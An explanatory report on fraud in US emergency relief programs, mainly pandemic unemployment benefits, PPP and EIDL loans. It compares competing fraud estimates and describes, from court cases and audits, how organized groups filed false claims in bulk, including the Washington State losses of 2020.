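# Automated Fraud and Capture in Emergency Relief Programs

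## What is emergency relief, and why is it easy to defraud?

Emergency relief is money that governments pay quickly to people, firms or organizations after a disaster, an epidemic or an economic shock. It ranges from a few hundred dollars for a family with a flooded kitchen to loans that keep a company's staff on the payroll. In its July 2025 report *Organized Fraud*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, puts the American response to COVID-19 alone at more than $4.6 trillion.

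Agencies that pay emergency relief need to know whether each applicant is who they claim to be and whether they qualify. Checking takes time, which applicants in an emergency may not have, so agencies have often taken applicants at their word and checked later, if at all.

### The stages of a payment

Federal aid to American households after a storm or wildfire still follows the usual order of events, with checks that some pandemic programs dropped. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the Individuals and Households Program, which helps with losses that insurance does not cover. The program opens only after the president declares an emergency or major disaster and authorizes this form of help.

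*Disaster Survivor FAQ* (Webster, 2024), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes how survivors apply for aid from FEMA. A homeowner who has lost a roof can apply online, by phone or in person, generally within 60 days of the disaster declaration. The homeowner declares under penalty of perjury that the application is true, and FEMA warns that knowingly lying can lead to up to five years in prison.

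FEMA then checks the applicant's identity, which most applicants never notice. It takes a Social Security number, searches public records, and asks for documents only if the search fails. Checking eligibility takes longer. A similar automated search can usually confirm that the applicant owned the house and lived in it, but property records cannot show that the roof is missing, so FEMA typically sends an inspector. An insured applicant must also provide the insurer's settlement or refusal. FEMA says the inspector usually calls within ten days, and Representative Frank Mrvan's *Tuesday, September 1, 2026* (2026), a daily update for storm survivors in northwest Indiana on the federal response there, gives the same figure. In practice the process has been slower. Webster cites GAO figures showing that the average wait between application and first inspection was 30 days from 2016 through 2018.

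If FEMA approves the claim, it pays by direct deposit or Treasury check. In fiscal year 2024 it could pay up to $42,500 for housing and another $42,500 for other needs. From 2016 to 2018, homeowners waited about 37 days on average for reimbursement, while FEMA approved Critical Needs Assistance, a separate payment for urgent needs, an average of 1.7 days after survivors applied.

Federal law requires FEMA to look for wrong payments after they go out and reclaim the money, though recipients can appeal. FEMA must waive the debt if its own error caused the payment and repayment would cause hardship, unless the case involves fraud. Staff report suspected fraud to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department. An OIG is a US agency's independent watchdog, and this one refers cases to the Justice Department.

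A pre-payment check tests identity or eligibility before the money is sent. Paying first and trying to recover wrong payments afterwards is called "pay and chase". In *A Framework for Managing Improper Payments in Emergency Assistance Programs* (2023), GAO advises agencies to prioritize pre-payment checks because they become less likely to recover the money as time passes.

### The programs that recur

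Four pandemic programs appear repeatedly in American audits and court records. By the end of 2024, courts had found 2,532 defendants guilty of fraud-related charges over pandemic relief, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025). Almost 95 percent of them had defrauded unemployment benefits or one of two small-business programs.

The federal Department of Labor oversees unemployment insurance (UI), and each state designs and runs its own program. In a regular claim, state staff review the application and can ask the former employer whether it is accurate. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), which Congress created in March 2020, extended benefits to self-employed people, independent contractors and others outside the regular system. Many of them had no employer a state could ask. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* compares the two procedures and shows no review step for PUA's first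 nine months. Applicants certified their own work history and eligibility, and the state approved and paid the claim. Recipients then certified each week that they still qualified. The average benefit was $232 a week across the 40 states that GAO analyzed.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) ran the other two programs, and GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (March 2025) explains how they differed. Under the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), a business applied to a private lender, which assessed and decided the application on the SBA's behalf. The SBA guaranteed the whole loan. If the borrower spent the money on payroll and other permitted costs, the SBA paid the lender and the borrower owed nothing. More than 5,000 lenders took part, about 800 of them new to SBA lending. Under the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan program (COVID-19 EIDL), the SBA dealt with applicants directly, making loans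 that they had to repay and smaller grants called advances.

| Program | Who applies | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA household aid | Households with uninsured losses after a declared disaster | FEMA | FEMA |
| Regular UI | Workers who have lost a job | The state | The state |
| PUA (2020–21) | Self-employed people and others outside regular UI | The state | The state, with federal money |
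| PPP (2020–21) | Small businesses and nonprofits | A private lender | The lender at first; the SBA on forgiveness or default |
| COVID-19 EIDL (2020–22) | Small businesses and nonprofits | The SBA | The SBA |

### Error, fraud and capture

An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount, including an underpayment. Improper payments can happen without anyone lying. GAO's *Improper Payments and Fraud* gives the example of an agency that has access to federal death records but doesn't check them and pays someone who has died.

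Fraud requires willful misrepresentation, and only a court or similar body can establish it, so auditors who find suspicious payments call them potential fraud. When GAO examined a sample of PUA payments, it found one email address linked to more than 2,000 other payments. That pattern is hard to explain innocently, but it doesn't establish fraud. Agencies also disagree about how suspicious a payment must be to count. The SBA uses "likely fraud" only for cases its staff have reviewed, and it concedes that the term has no agreed threshold. This lack of agreement helps explain why estimates of pandemic losses differ so widely.

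Identity fraud means applying in the name of someone else or of a person who does not exist. GAO describes one group that stole hundreds of identities in 2020 and used them to seek unemployment benefits and federal stimulus payments. A victim who later loses a job may find that a stranger has already claimed benefits in their name. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a genuine Social Security number and a made-up name, to create an applicant who does not exist.

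In eligibility fraud, a real applicant gives false information to qualify for aid. COVID-19 EIDL was open only to businesses that were operating on January 31, 2020, and the SBA at first accepted the applicant's word for the date. Its inspector general later compared those statements with federal registration dates. According to *Self-certification procedures may increase fraud risk in pandemic response programs* (2020), an article from the joint committee of inspectors general that oversees pandemic spending, the SBA had approved 22,706 loans and 45,385 advances, worth nearly $1.1 billion together, for applicants who registered after the cutoff. Some of them may have been in business before they registered, so a late registration makes their eligibility doubtful but doesn't prove they lied.

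Capture is the diversion of relief to well-placed parties through their influence over a program's design, routing or delivery. It can be legal. In one case the government considered illegal, it accused a PPP lender of cutting steps from its standard vetting of borrowers to process more loans and collect more fees. The lender could profit this way even if no applicant forged anything. GAO reports that the lender, by then bankrupt, settled in 2024.

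### What an emergency changes

Administrators of ordinary benefit programs have had years to learn who applies and what can go wrong, but those running emergency programs may have only days. The SBA opened PPP on April 3, 2020, one week after the CARES Act, the main US pandemic relief law, took effect. Lenders approved more than 1.6 million loans, for nearly $342.3 billion, in the first 14 days. Later that year, FEMA took 11 days to launch a supplement for lost wages.

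Existing systems had to handle far more claims and loans than they were built for. According to GAO, states received more than 42 million unemployment claims in the ten weeks between March 21 and May 30, 2020, about eight times the 5.1 million they received in all of fiscal year 2019. The SBA reported that by October 2020 it had paid out more than three times as much as all the disaster loans it had made since its creation in 1953.

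Many applicants were also new to the agencies, which had no history on them. Programs turned to self-certification, accepting a signed statement as proof of eligibility. FEMA collects signed statements too, but it then checks them against records and often inspects the house. Applications moved online at the same time, so people no longer had to apply in person and could file in several states from one place, or have software file for them.

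Political pressure also discouraged verification. Ortiz notes in *Improper Payments in Pandemic Assistance Programs* that federal law already required agencies to verify identity and eligibility before paying pandemic funds, using Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that checks payees against lists such as death records. Yet when the Labor Department's inspector general objected to self-certification in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), the department's leaders answered that the CARES Act required only self-certification, not proof of employment. Congress added a documentation rule in December 2020, nine months into the program.

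GAO organizes these conditions with the fraud triangle, a model that the criminologist Donald Cressey developed to explain why individuals commit fraud. Its three sides are opportunity, incentive and rationalization. Weak checks and large sums created the opportunity. Hardship was one incentive, since 26.5 million American workers had filed jobless claims by the third week of April 2020. Officials told GAO that organized criminals were also drawn to public programs, which they saw as a high-value target with far less risk than drug trafficking. People rationalize fraud by telling themselves, for instance, that everyone is doing it or that they are only taking what the government owes them.

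The model fits an opportunist better than a crime syndicate, because a syndicate hardly needs an excuse to commit fraud. That limits how well it applies here, since 46 percent of 1,875 convicted defendants in GAO's review had faced conspiracy charges, a rough sign of group activity. The model is still useful to relief agencies because opportunity depends largely on how they design the program, while they can do little about a recession or public morals in the month they have to pay.

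### The case for paying fast

Emergency relief has to arrive before people run out of money. A tenant who loses a job in April owes rent in May, and a restaurant with two weeks of cash will not be saved by a better-vetted grant in the autumn. Delay mostly hurts honest people, starting with those who have the least savings. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022) found that administrative problems had impaired American states' ability to meet the needs of jobless workers, both historically and during downturns. One state tried to connect Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) to a mainframe system from the 1970s, which caused errors that delayed eligible claimants or turned them away.

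Some loss to fraud may be worth accepting in order to pay people quickly. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for $1,000 and 50 of them are lying. Paying everyone immediately loses $50,000. A check that catches all 50 but delays the other 950 payments by a month is worthwhile only if the delay does less than about $53 of harm to each honest applicant, ignoring the cost of the check itself. A household facing eviction would lose far more than that by waiting a month.

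Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 applicants are lying. The break-even cost of delay rises to $1,000 per honest applicant, and the same check is easier to justify. The argument for speed therefore depends on the share of false applications, which changes with the program's reputation. Federal officials told GAO that fraudsters celebrated their successes on social media and that further attempts followed. An agency that budgets for a 5 percent loss and lets it be known that nobody is checking may lose more than that.

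Fraud can also slow relief. A state official told GAO that fraud had made it harder for staff to help legitimate applicants and had lengthened waits. Some delays are unrelated to checking applicants. An Associated Press analysis found that President Trump was taking longer to approve disaster aid (*Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says*, ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026). That wait begins before any household can file a claim.

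The arithmetic above is also based on a check that takes a month. A roof inspection may take that long, but a search of public records doesn't have to. According to GAO, agencies attributed about 59 percent of their estimated improper payments across all federal programs in fiscal year 2022 to a failure to consult existing information that they could access. Most of that money was ordinary spending, however, and in an emergency, the records an agency can normally access may be out of date or may not cover a self-employed driver applying for the first time. Whether relief agencies have to choose between speed and control therefore depends on whether checks can be both fast and effective when millions of people apply at once.

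## How much US pandemic relief was stolen, and how good are the estimates?

How much checking an emergency program needs depends on how many of its applications are false. Nobody knows that number for US pandemic relief, and GAO expects that nobody ever will with certainty. The main estimates cover unemployment benefits, PPP and COVID-19 EIDL, which together account for less than half of the $4.5 trillion that 48 federal agencies distributed. Prosecutors have brought fraud cases over at least 19 programs. For the programs with estimates, the combined loss is about $136 billion or about $335 billion, depending on whose figures are used.

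### Unemployment benefits

In September 2023 GAO estimated that fraud in unemployment programs had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits. The estimate covers regular and temporary programs in all 53 state and territorial systems. GAO extrapolated it from a sample of payments that it examined closely.

PUA was the largest unknown. *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* (Weidinger and Simon, 2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes how GAO investigated it. The Labor Department had already drawn a nationally representative sample of 2,540 PUA cases from 26 states and territories to measure payment errors. GAO searched a subset of those case files for 18 known indicators of fraud. It also checked the claimants against federal death records, a national directory of new hires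 and a Social Security system that verifies identity details. A claimant listed in the hiring directory, for instance, may have been working while drawing benefits.

GAO did not count a single warning sign as fraud unless the recipient was dead. In all other cases it required several warning signs, according to The Washington Times (2023), and its staff reviewed the sampled payments by hand. GAO then extended the results to the whole system using an econometric model of claims and economic conditions, along with imputation, which fills gaps in data with values predicted from related data.

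GAO's range incorporates a 95 percent confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in judging which payments were fraudulent. Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reported the Labor Department's objection that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud". The department thought GAO had relied too heavily on a small sample and wanted the result called an estimate of "fraud risk".

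The small sample makes GAO's estimate less precise, but not necessarily too high. The objection about fraud risk is stronger, because no court had ruled on the sampled payments and GAO was inferring fraud from records. But GAO could also have missed some fraud, since a thief with a complete set of someone's real details might trigger few indicators or none. GAO's forensic audit director told Federal News Network, in *This line of federal improper spending is among the most galling*, that the estimate was "likely understated" because GAO lacked a full picture of fraudulent cases to sample from.

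GAO's earlier estimate was much lower, at "over $60 billion". GAO took the low end of the Labor Department's 2021 fraud rate for regular unemployment insurance and applied it to all unemployment spending. The department's inspector general used a rate of 8.57 percent and got $76 billion. Both calculations assumed that PUA lost no larger a share to fraud than regular unemployment insurance, even though its applicants certified their own eligibility. GAO warned at the time that the true rate "could be substantially higher", MeriTalk reported. Working backwards from the new total, Weidinger and Simon calculated that PUA would have lost between 15 and 26 percent to fraud if the other programs lost about 9 percent.

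Separate audit work supports a rate in that range. In the first six months after the CARES Act, four states paid about one in every five PUA dollars to likely fraudsters, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OIG Oversight of the Unemployment Insurance Program*, a summary of the office's audits and investigations. Four states in the months when the program was most vulnerable to fraud can't represent the whole country, but the result makes GAO's higher estimate more believable than the $60 billion estimate it replaced.

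By May 2023 states had confirmed and reported $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments, about a twentieth of GAO's lower bound. States report a payment as fraudulent only after investigating it, and some reported very little. Seven told the Labor Department that PUA had produced no overpayments.

The inspector general also searched claims data for six suspicious patterns and found $46.9 billion in potential fraud between March 2020 and April 2022. Most of it, $29.0 billion, was paid on claims whose Social Security numbers were used in more than one state. Another $16.3 billion went to claims with suspicious email accounts. The rest involved dead people, federal prisoners, children under 14 and people aged 100 or older. Some of the flagged claimants may have been honest, such as a worker who lost jobs in two states. The total also leaves out any stolen identities that didn't fit one of the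 six patterns.

Some private estimates are much higher. Blake Hall, chief executive of the identity-checking company ID.me, suggested that losses could reach $400 billion, about three times GAO's upper bound. A high estimate could help ID.me sell its checks, and this one covers all misspending, only part of which is fraud.

### Why an error rate is not a fraud rate

In August 2023 the Labor Department reported that 35.9 percent of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) payments were improper. That rate combines 17.0 percent that was overpaid, 1.5 percent that was underpaid, and 17.4 percent for which reviewers could not tell whether the payment was right, so it does not show how much criminals took.

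According to GAO, federal agencies count a payment as improper when missing or insufficient documents leave them unable to determine whether it was proper. Such a payment could have gone to a self-employed driver who lost all work but kept poor records, or to someone who invented a driver's identity. Overpayments also include both fraud and mistakes, such as a claimant accidentally misstating a week's earnings. GAO adds that a payment can be improper even when the right person received the right amount, if the agency skipped a legally required step.

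Regular unemployment insurance can have a high rate of improper payments with little fraud. Its improper payment rate exceeded 10 percent in 17 of the last 20 years for which the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General gives figures. Common causes included claimants who could not show that they had looked for work and employers who were slow to explain why someone had left. Weidinger and Simon report that fraud accounted for less than 3 percent of improper payments in the two years before the pandemic.

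PUA attracted far more fraud than that. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a joint committee of US inspectors general, describes a significant portion of the improper payments as likely fraudulent in *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic*. But Labor officials told their inspector general that nobody could derive a PUA fraud rate from the department's small review. GAO used some of the same cases but re-examined them specifically for signs of fraud.

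The often-repeated figure of $191 billion is an estimate of improper payments, which include errors as well as fraud. The Labor Department's inspector general calculated it by multiplying $888 billion in pandemic unemployment benefits by an improper payment rate of 21.52 percent. The department had measured that rate in regular unemployment insurance and then applied it to two of the pandemic programs, but not to PUA. Weidinger and Simon expect the total to reach $240 billion or more once it includes PUA's higher rate. Compared with these two totals, GAO's range implies that fraud made up about 40 to 70 percent of the misspent money. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods, but it suggests that ordinary error could account for much of the rest.

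### The dispute over small-business loans

For PPP and COVID-19 EIDL, the widest disagreement is between the Small Business Administration (SBA) and its own inspector general. In June 2023 the inspector general estimated that the SBA had disbursed more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent loans, about 17 percent of the money in the two programs. COVID-19 EIDL accounted for $136 billion, about a third of its disbursements, and PPP for $64 billion, about 8 percent. The SBA disputed the estimate. Its *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023), published the same month, put likely fraud at $36 billion, or 3 percent.

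Differences in program coverage explain almost none of the gap between the two figures. The SBA's total includes two later programs that the other figure leaves out, one for restaurants and one for live-performance venues, but the SBA's own fraud rates imply that those two lost less than $300 million combined.

How thoroughly each office investigated after finding a warning sign matters more. The inspector general's analysts searched loan data for indicators such as loans that shared a bank account or an internet address. These indicators are sensible because someone who applies for 20 invented businesses has to collect the money somewhere. But the owner of three real restaurants may use one bank account, and clients of the same accountant may share an internet address because they all applied from the accountant's office.

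The SBA calls a loan with such an indicator "potentially fraudulent" and compares this first screening to an airport metal detector, which often goes off for something harmless. Its narrower term, "likely fraud", requires a staff review. The agency found indicators on more than $400 billion in applications, loans, grants and awards. Its staff then carried out over 3.4 million reviews, which cleared many of the flags and reduced the total to $36 billion. Under the broad definition, the SBA had flagged twice as much money as its inspector general did, although the $400 billion includes applications as well as money already paid.

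GAO also screened the two programs itself and found at least one fraud indicator for 3.7 million of 13.4 million recipients. The SBA expected to refer about 744,000 paid loans, grants and awards to its inspector general as likely fraud.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the SBA's reviewers were right to clear the rest. They looked at individual files, which a search for shared bank accounts does not do, but later audits give reasons to doubt their decisions. GAO cites a June 2024 inspector general report that the SBA had paid potentially ineligible applicants on the Do Not Pay lists without enough evidence to justify it. GAO also learned that about 2 million of the SBA's almost 3 million COVID-19 EIDL referrals were unusable because they lacked key details, duplicated other referrals or contained wrong information. The poor referrals make the reviewers' judgments harder to trust,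 though they do not prove that reviewers let fraudulent loans through. Part of the $36 billion is also a projection for loans that staff had not finished reviewing.

Both sides had a stake in the estimates. The SBA was assessing programs it had run, and its report attributes 86 percent of the fraud to the first nine months of the pandemic, before the Biden administration took office. Gene Sperling, who coordinated the White House's pandemic spending, similarly said in an interview that Fortune (2023) published that whatever the total, the fraud came overwhelmingly from three programs designed in 2020. The inspector general was seeking money for more investigations.

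Both methods can also miss a careful liar. Suppose the owner of a real bakery applied once, from home, and doubled the payroll on the form. A search for shared accounts would find nothing, and an SBA reviewer would see the file only if another check flagged it or a random audit picked it. The inspector general's total can therefore include honest borrowers and omit dishonest ones. On this evidence, $36 billion looks like a low estimate of what people stole, while $200 billion is closer to the amount that deserved investigation. Thoroughly investigating a random sample of loans would narrow the gap more than another search for shared bank accounts.

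### What courts have established

By the end of 2024 the Justice Department had announced criminal charges against at least 3,096 defendants over pandemic relief. GAO found that 2,415 of them had pleaded guilty and another 117 had been convicted at trial. Courts had sentenced 2,143 of those 2,532 defendants and sent 81 percent of those sentenced to prison, mostly for between one and five years. GAO compiled the numbers from public announcements and court records, so they are minimums.

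The number of convictions depends heavily on how many cases investigators can handle. Before the pandemic, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General opened about 100 unemployment matters a year. It has opened more than 209,000 since April 2020, and by January 2025 its investigations had led to charges against more than 2,075 people. It had returned over 45,000 other matters to the states because the cases did not meet federal prosecution guidelines. More cases may follow, since Congress has extended the deadline for prosecuting PPP and COVID-19 EIDL fraud from five years to ten. In January 2025 lawmakers introduced a bill to do the same for pandemic unemployment fraud.

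Governments have recovered little of the money. By the end of 2023, forfeiture cases had yielded more than $1 billion, and courts had ordered over $882 million in restitution, which defendants may not pay. The Justice Department secured another $500 million or more in civil settlements and judgments by the end of 2024. States had recovered $1.3 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments by October 2023, according to Weidinger and Simon. Some of these sums probably overlap, but even their uncorrected total of about $3.7 billion is less than 3 percent of the lower combined estimate of $136 billion.

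The SBA reports a much larger number, $30 billion, which includes seizures, money returned by banks and voluntary repayments. Ware (2023), the agency's inspector general, told Congress that financial institutions had returned over $8 billion in COVID-19 EIDL funds and borrowers another $20 billion. Some borrowers may have repaid for honest reasons. For example, a restaurant might have taken a loan in 2020 as a precaution and returned it when business recovered. The $8 billion from banks is more likely to be recovered fraud, but the figure does not show how much of the money was stolen.

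In 2024 GAO estimated fraud across the whole federal government using data from fiscal years 2018 through 2022, but it warns that nobody can separate the pandemic share from the rest. The table lists the main figures, which should not simply be added together because they count different things.

| Source | Figure | Coverage | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | $100–135 billion | All unemployment programs, April 2020–May 2023 | Estimated fraud | Extrapolates from a small sample |
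| Department of Labor Office of Inspector General | $46.9 billion | Unemployment claims, March 2020–April 2022 | Potential fraud | Covers only six suspicious patterns |
| Department of Labor Office of Inspector General | At least $191 billion | Pandemic unemployment benefits | Improper payments | Mixes error with fraud; omits PUA's own rate |
| State agencies | $5.3 billion | Unemployment programs, March 2020–March 2023 | Fraudulent overpayments identified | Depends on what states investigated and reported |
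| SBA inspector general | Over $200 billion | PPP and COVID-19 EIDL | Potential fraud | Warning signs can have innocent causes |
| Small Business Administration | $36 billion | PPP, COVID-19 EIDL and two smaller programs | Likely fraud | Relies on the agency's own reviews and a projection |
| Federal courts | 2,532 defendants guilty | All pandemic programs, to December 2024 | Pleas and convictions | Limited by investigators' capacity |

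### Automated filing

None of these estimates measures how much of the loss came from automated filing. They are based on payment records and claimants' details, where a false claim can look the same whether a person or software filled it in.

The available evidence on whether the fraud was automated is indirect. In one audit, the Labor Department's inspector general found a claim that listed the same three-bedroom house as 90 other claims and the same email address as 145 others. Somebody was filing in bulk, but a few people with a list of stolen names could have done that by hand over several weeks. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee reviewed 45 unemployment fraud cases from 2020 and found stolen identities in 35 of them and two or more conspirators in 29. A group that size could have divided up the typing or run a script. To tell the difference, investigators would need to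 match records of when each application arrived, and from what device, to claims that later proved false.

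## How were false applications filed in bulk during the pandemic?

Bulk filing means submitting many false applications in a short time, by hand or with software. Court records and state audits describe how it worked in more detail than payment data can. In its July 2025 study of organized groups, GAO divides a typical scheme into four stages: gathering identities and documents, submitting applications, avoiding detection, and moving the money.

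Fatiu Ismaila Lawal and Sakiru Olanrewaju Ambali, two Nigerian men living in Canada, used stolen identities to submit more than 1,700 unemployment claims to over 25 states, according to a January 2025 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, *Nigerian who defrauded U.S. pandemic aid programs of more than $1 million*. The pair sought about $25 million and obtained about $2.7 million. Lawal filed at least 790 of the claims, each in a different worker's name. A federal judge sentenced him to 54 months in prison, and Ambali had already received 42 months.

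### Gathering identities

Lawal had more than 14,000 stolen identities. GAO found that organized groups buy stolen and synthetic identities in large volumes on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users, so fraudsters did not have to steal records themselves. The Washington State Auditor's *Washington's Unemployment Benefit Programs in 2020* (2021) traces the supply to earlier data breaches. The largest it mentions, at the credit reporting company Equifax in 2017, exposed Social Security numbers and other details of 145 million Americans. Hackers had therefore done most of the automated work of this stage, copying personal records in bulk, before the pandemic began.

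Fraudsters used a large but uncertain number of stolen identities. In *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach* (2026), the executive director of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) told Congress that funded applications in the main unemployment and small-business programs contained over 1.4 million potentially stolen or invalid Social Security numbers. Some of the invalid numbers may be typing mistakes.

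In 2021 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reviewed messages on more than 25 chat forums, some with thousands of participants, where sellers offered stolen identities and guides to filing in particular states. The advertisements are weak evidence that the guides worked, since one seller was still offering help with PPP loans after the program had closed, and buyers worried about being cheated.

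Victims often learned of the theft only when something went wrong. Philip Payton, a violinist who lost his job when Broadway closed, stopped receiving unemployment benefits from New York in September 2020. The state told him he had a claim in another state, which turned out to be Texas, and he missed eight months of payments before New York restarted them. Americans filed nearly 400,000 complaints in 2020 that someone had used their identity to claim government benefits, up from about 13,000 in 2019.

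### Submitting applications

GAO describes large criminal enterprises in which one cell obtained identities, another prepared and submitted documents, and a third moved the proceeds.

Some fraudsters used bots, programs that imitate a human user, to enter stolen details into state websites. ProPublica reported that one bot repeatedly completed New York's unemployment application, citing a single unnamed person familiar with the attack. It did not give the number of claims.

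The evidence of hand filing is somewhat better. Washington State's auditors found that fraudsters had hired people to type details into the state's system rather than automate the forms, which may have helped the claims pass as genuine. Carlos Asuncion of F5, a cybersecurity company, told ProPublica that filing patterns pointed to hired workers in China, Brazil, Bolivia, Mexico and West Africa. Job ads for such work often appeared on websites where people earn pennies for small online tasks, and Asuncion said the labor could cost less than writing a script and maintaining it. Security companies gain business when attacks look technically advanced, so his account of low-paid typing is somewhat more credible.

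Other organizers recruited the applicants. LexBlog's *PPP Loan Fraud* (2026) describes a man from Midlothian, Illinois, who received four years in prison for submitting more than 100 false PPP applications and teaching others to submit them. He and two accomplices recruited applicants between March and June 2021 and sought more than $2 million. Rivkin Radler's *COVID 19 Pandemic Fraud Enforcement Efforts Overview* (2025), a law firm's review of prosecutions, describes a defendant in western Washington who filed over 125 applications with the help of more than 50 people. They applied to several programs, including emergency rental assistance, and submitted false paperwork that included bank statements and landlords' attestations.

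This kind of recruiting is common in what GAO calls opportunistically organized groups, which form when someone learns of a scheme and brings in friends or relatives for a fee. The recruiting depends on personal contact, and the number of applications grows with the number of people who agree to take part.

The PRAC uncovered a larger scheme involving more than 450 applications from over 100 applicants across 24 states, which produced $2.6 million in funded loans. Dieffenbach did not explain in testimony whether the applicants were recruited, invented or victims of identity theft, or how the applications were filed. The case is therefore evidence of coordination across states, but not of automation.

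### Avoiding detection

Agencies send messages about each claim, so people who filed hundreds of false claims often used a shared inbox to read them all in one place.

In 2021 federal prosecutors accused Chukwuemeka Onyegbula, an IT engineer at a Nigerian oil company, of filing at least 253 false unemployment claims with 17 states. StateScoop's *Nigerian man indicted in pandemic unemployment fraud scheme* reports that he allegedly used an American alias and variants of a single email address. State systems treated the variants as different addresses, but all the replies reached one account. Prosecutors said he collected nearly $290,000 between April 2020 and February 2021, and accused him and his associates of taking another $54,000 from the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan program.

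Lawal and Ambali ran a larger version of this scheme. They created about 800 email addresses on four internet domains that Lawal had set up for the purpose. Prosecutors also alleged, in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two Nigerian citizens indicted for attempting to defraud the United States*, that they had filed some 900 claims through 13 Google accounts, or about 70 claims per account.

Bulk filing relied heavily on ordinary email software, regardless of who typed the forms. Using email also left evidence. Investigators who searched the account in Onyegbula's case found a visa application receipt, banking information and his son's homework. GAO's list of signs that distinguish organized groups starts with bursts of activity and shared details, which are hard to avoid when filing in bulk.

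Groups also disguised where they were filing from, hid behind shell companies and moved to another program when one scheme stopped working. Spreading claims across states helped too, because the states could not readily compare them. The Labor Department reported that one person used a single Social Security number to claim unemployment benefits in 40 states, 29 of which paid a total of $222,532.

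### Moving the money

A thief profits from an approved claim only when the money reaches an account the thief controls. Lawal and Ambali had benefits sent to cash cards and to money mules, people who receive stolen funds and pass them on. According to prosecutors, they also opened bank accounts in victims' names.

Some money mules knowingly take part for a fee, while others are deceived. GAO found that groups used them to route money through several accounts, sometimes in small sums, to make it harder for investigators to trace. Software can speed up the transfers, but this stage relied more than the others on people with accounts in the right country. It also gave banks a chance to spot and freeze suspicious payments.

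### Washington State in spring 2020

In late April 2020, a federal agency warned an investigator at Washington's Employment Security Department, which pays the state's unemployment benefits, about claims filed in the names of people still working for the City of Seattle. The department had assigned that investigator to help answer a surge of calls from claimants, so the fraud manager gave the case to someone else. More reports arrived over the next two weeks. In WNYC's *Snail Mail And Debit Cards*, the department's commissioner, Suzi LeVine, recalled a trickle that became "more of a flood" early in the week of May 11.

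On May 14 the Secret Service issued an alert about false unemployment claims in Washington and other states, and the department announced that it was suspending payments for two days. LeVine soon acknowledged that criminals had already taken "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to The Columbian's *Missed red flags helped Nigerian fraud ring bilk Washington's unemployment system*.

The department eventually identified $647 million in fraudulent payments for 2020. It had paid more than $570 million of that in two weeks of May, on over 100,000 claims. The average was about $5,700 a claim, partly because PUA automatically backdated payments to the date people said they had lost their work.

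The Washington State Auditor's *Fraud Investigation Report* (2021), published the same day as the first report, counted 191,634 claims by imposters, including some that the department stopped before payment. It listed another $458 million in imposter claims as "questionable", bringing the possible total to $1.1 billion. The department objected that many of these claims were unresolved or had nothing to do with the May attack. When the department ran the same search a month later, the questionable amount had fallen to about $222 million. The $647 million is the firmer figure, but it could be too low because the department improved its detection tools during the year and did not recheck earlier claims with them.

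Much of the early attention went to Scattered Canary, a Nigerian group that the email security company Agari had been tracking. By Agari's account, the group began with Craigslist scams in 2009, moved on to phishing and then tax fraud, and was targeting government agencies by 2017. In spring 2020, Agari found that the group had used 259 variants of one email address to create accounts on state and federal websites, and 47 prepaid card accounts to receive the money. The group had filed at least 174 claims in Washington since April 29.

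Agari calculated that the 174 claims could have cost Washington at most $4.7 million, if the state paid the maximum benefit on every one for 26 weeks. That is less than 1 percent of what the state lost, and the claims made up less than 0.1 percent of the imposter claims that the auditor counted. Agari saw only part of Scattered Canary's activity, so the group may have filed many more. But the published evidence doesn't show that one group caused most of the loss, and the state's auditors thought other organized criminals had probably taken part.

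Scattered Canary also moved quickly to new states. On May 15, the day after Washington announced its suspension, the group began filing at least 17 claims in Massachusetts, and two days later it filed its first two in Hawaii.

Washington's response appears to have worked. From May 26 the department reviewed backdated claims for fraud before paying them, and on May 29 it imposed a second two-day hold. The auditors found no significant payments to fraudsters after the May wave, although that finding depends on the department's ability to recognize fraud.

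The new checks made honest claimants wait longer. Average payment times had dropped to nine days in late March, but people who received their first payment in early August had waited an average of 70 days or more. The department was also handling record numbers of claims with too few trained staff, which added to the delay.

By March 2021 the department had recovered $370 million, or 57 percent of the known loss, a far higher share than governments recovered nationally. Financial institutions returned most of that money. The fraudsters had filed the claims in only weeks but had more trouble getting the money out of the banking system.

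### How much of the filing was automated?

Few of the documented cases would have required a bot. Onyegbula's alleged 253 claims over about ten months come to less than one a day. Scattered Canary's known claims in Washington averaged about nine a day, which one or two people could have filed by hand. If each form took half an hour, Lawal's 790 claims would have needed about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work.

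Washington's losses as a whole are harder to explain by hand typing. At half an hour each, the 100,000 claims behind the two worst weeks would have taken 50,000 hours, or more than 600 people typing full time for two weeks. Several groups with hired workers could have managed it, especially if they filed some of the claims earlier. But scripts would have made the job much easier and may well have filed some of the claims. The state's auditors reported that fraudsters used typists, but the auditors did not estimate how many claims the typists filed.

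Other evidence of automation is suggestive at best. Officials told GAO that organized groups may use bots and AI to file claims seconds or minutes apart, but GAO did not measure how often this happened. Jon Coss, who headed a Thomson Reuters unit that helps states detect false claims, told ProPublica that one state had received such claims from internet addresses in nearly 170 countries. But criminals can disguise their location, and claims from addresses around the world could come from hired typists as well as bots.

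In its April 2025 report, GAO found that people of all backgrounds had defrauded pandemic programs, many with no apparent link to organized crime. Fewer than half of the convicted defendants had faced conspiracy charges, which also suggests that many offenders were not part of an organized group.

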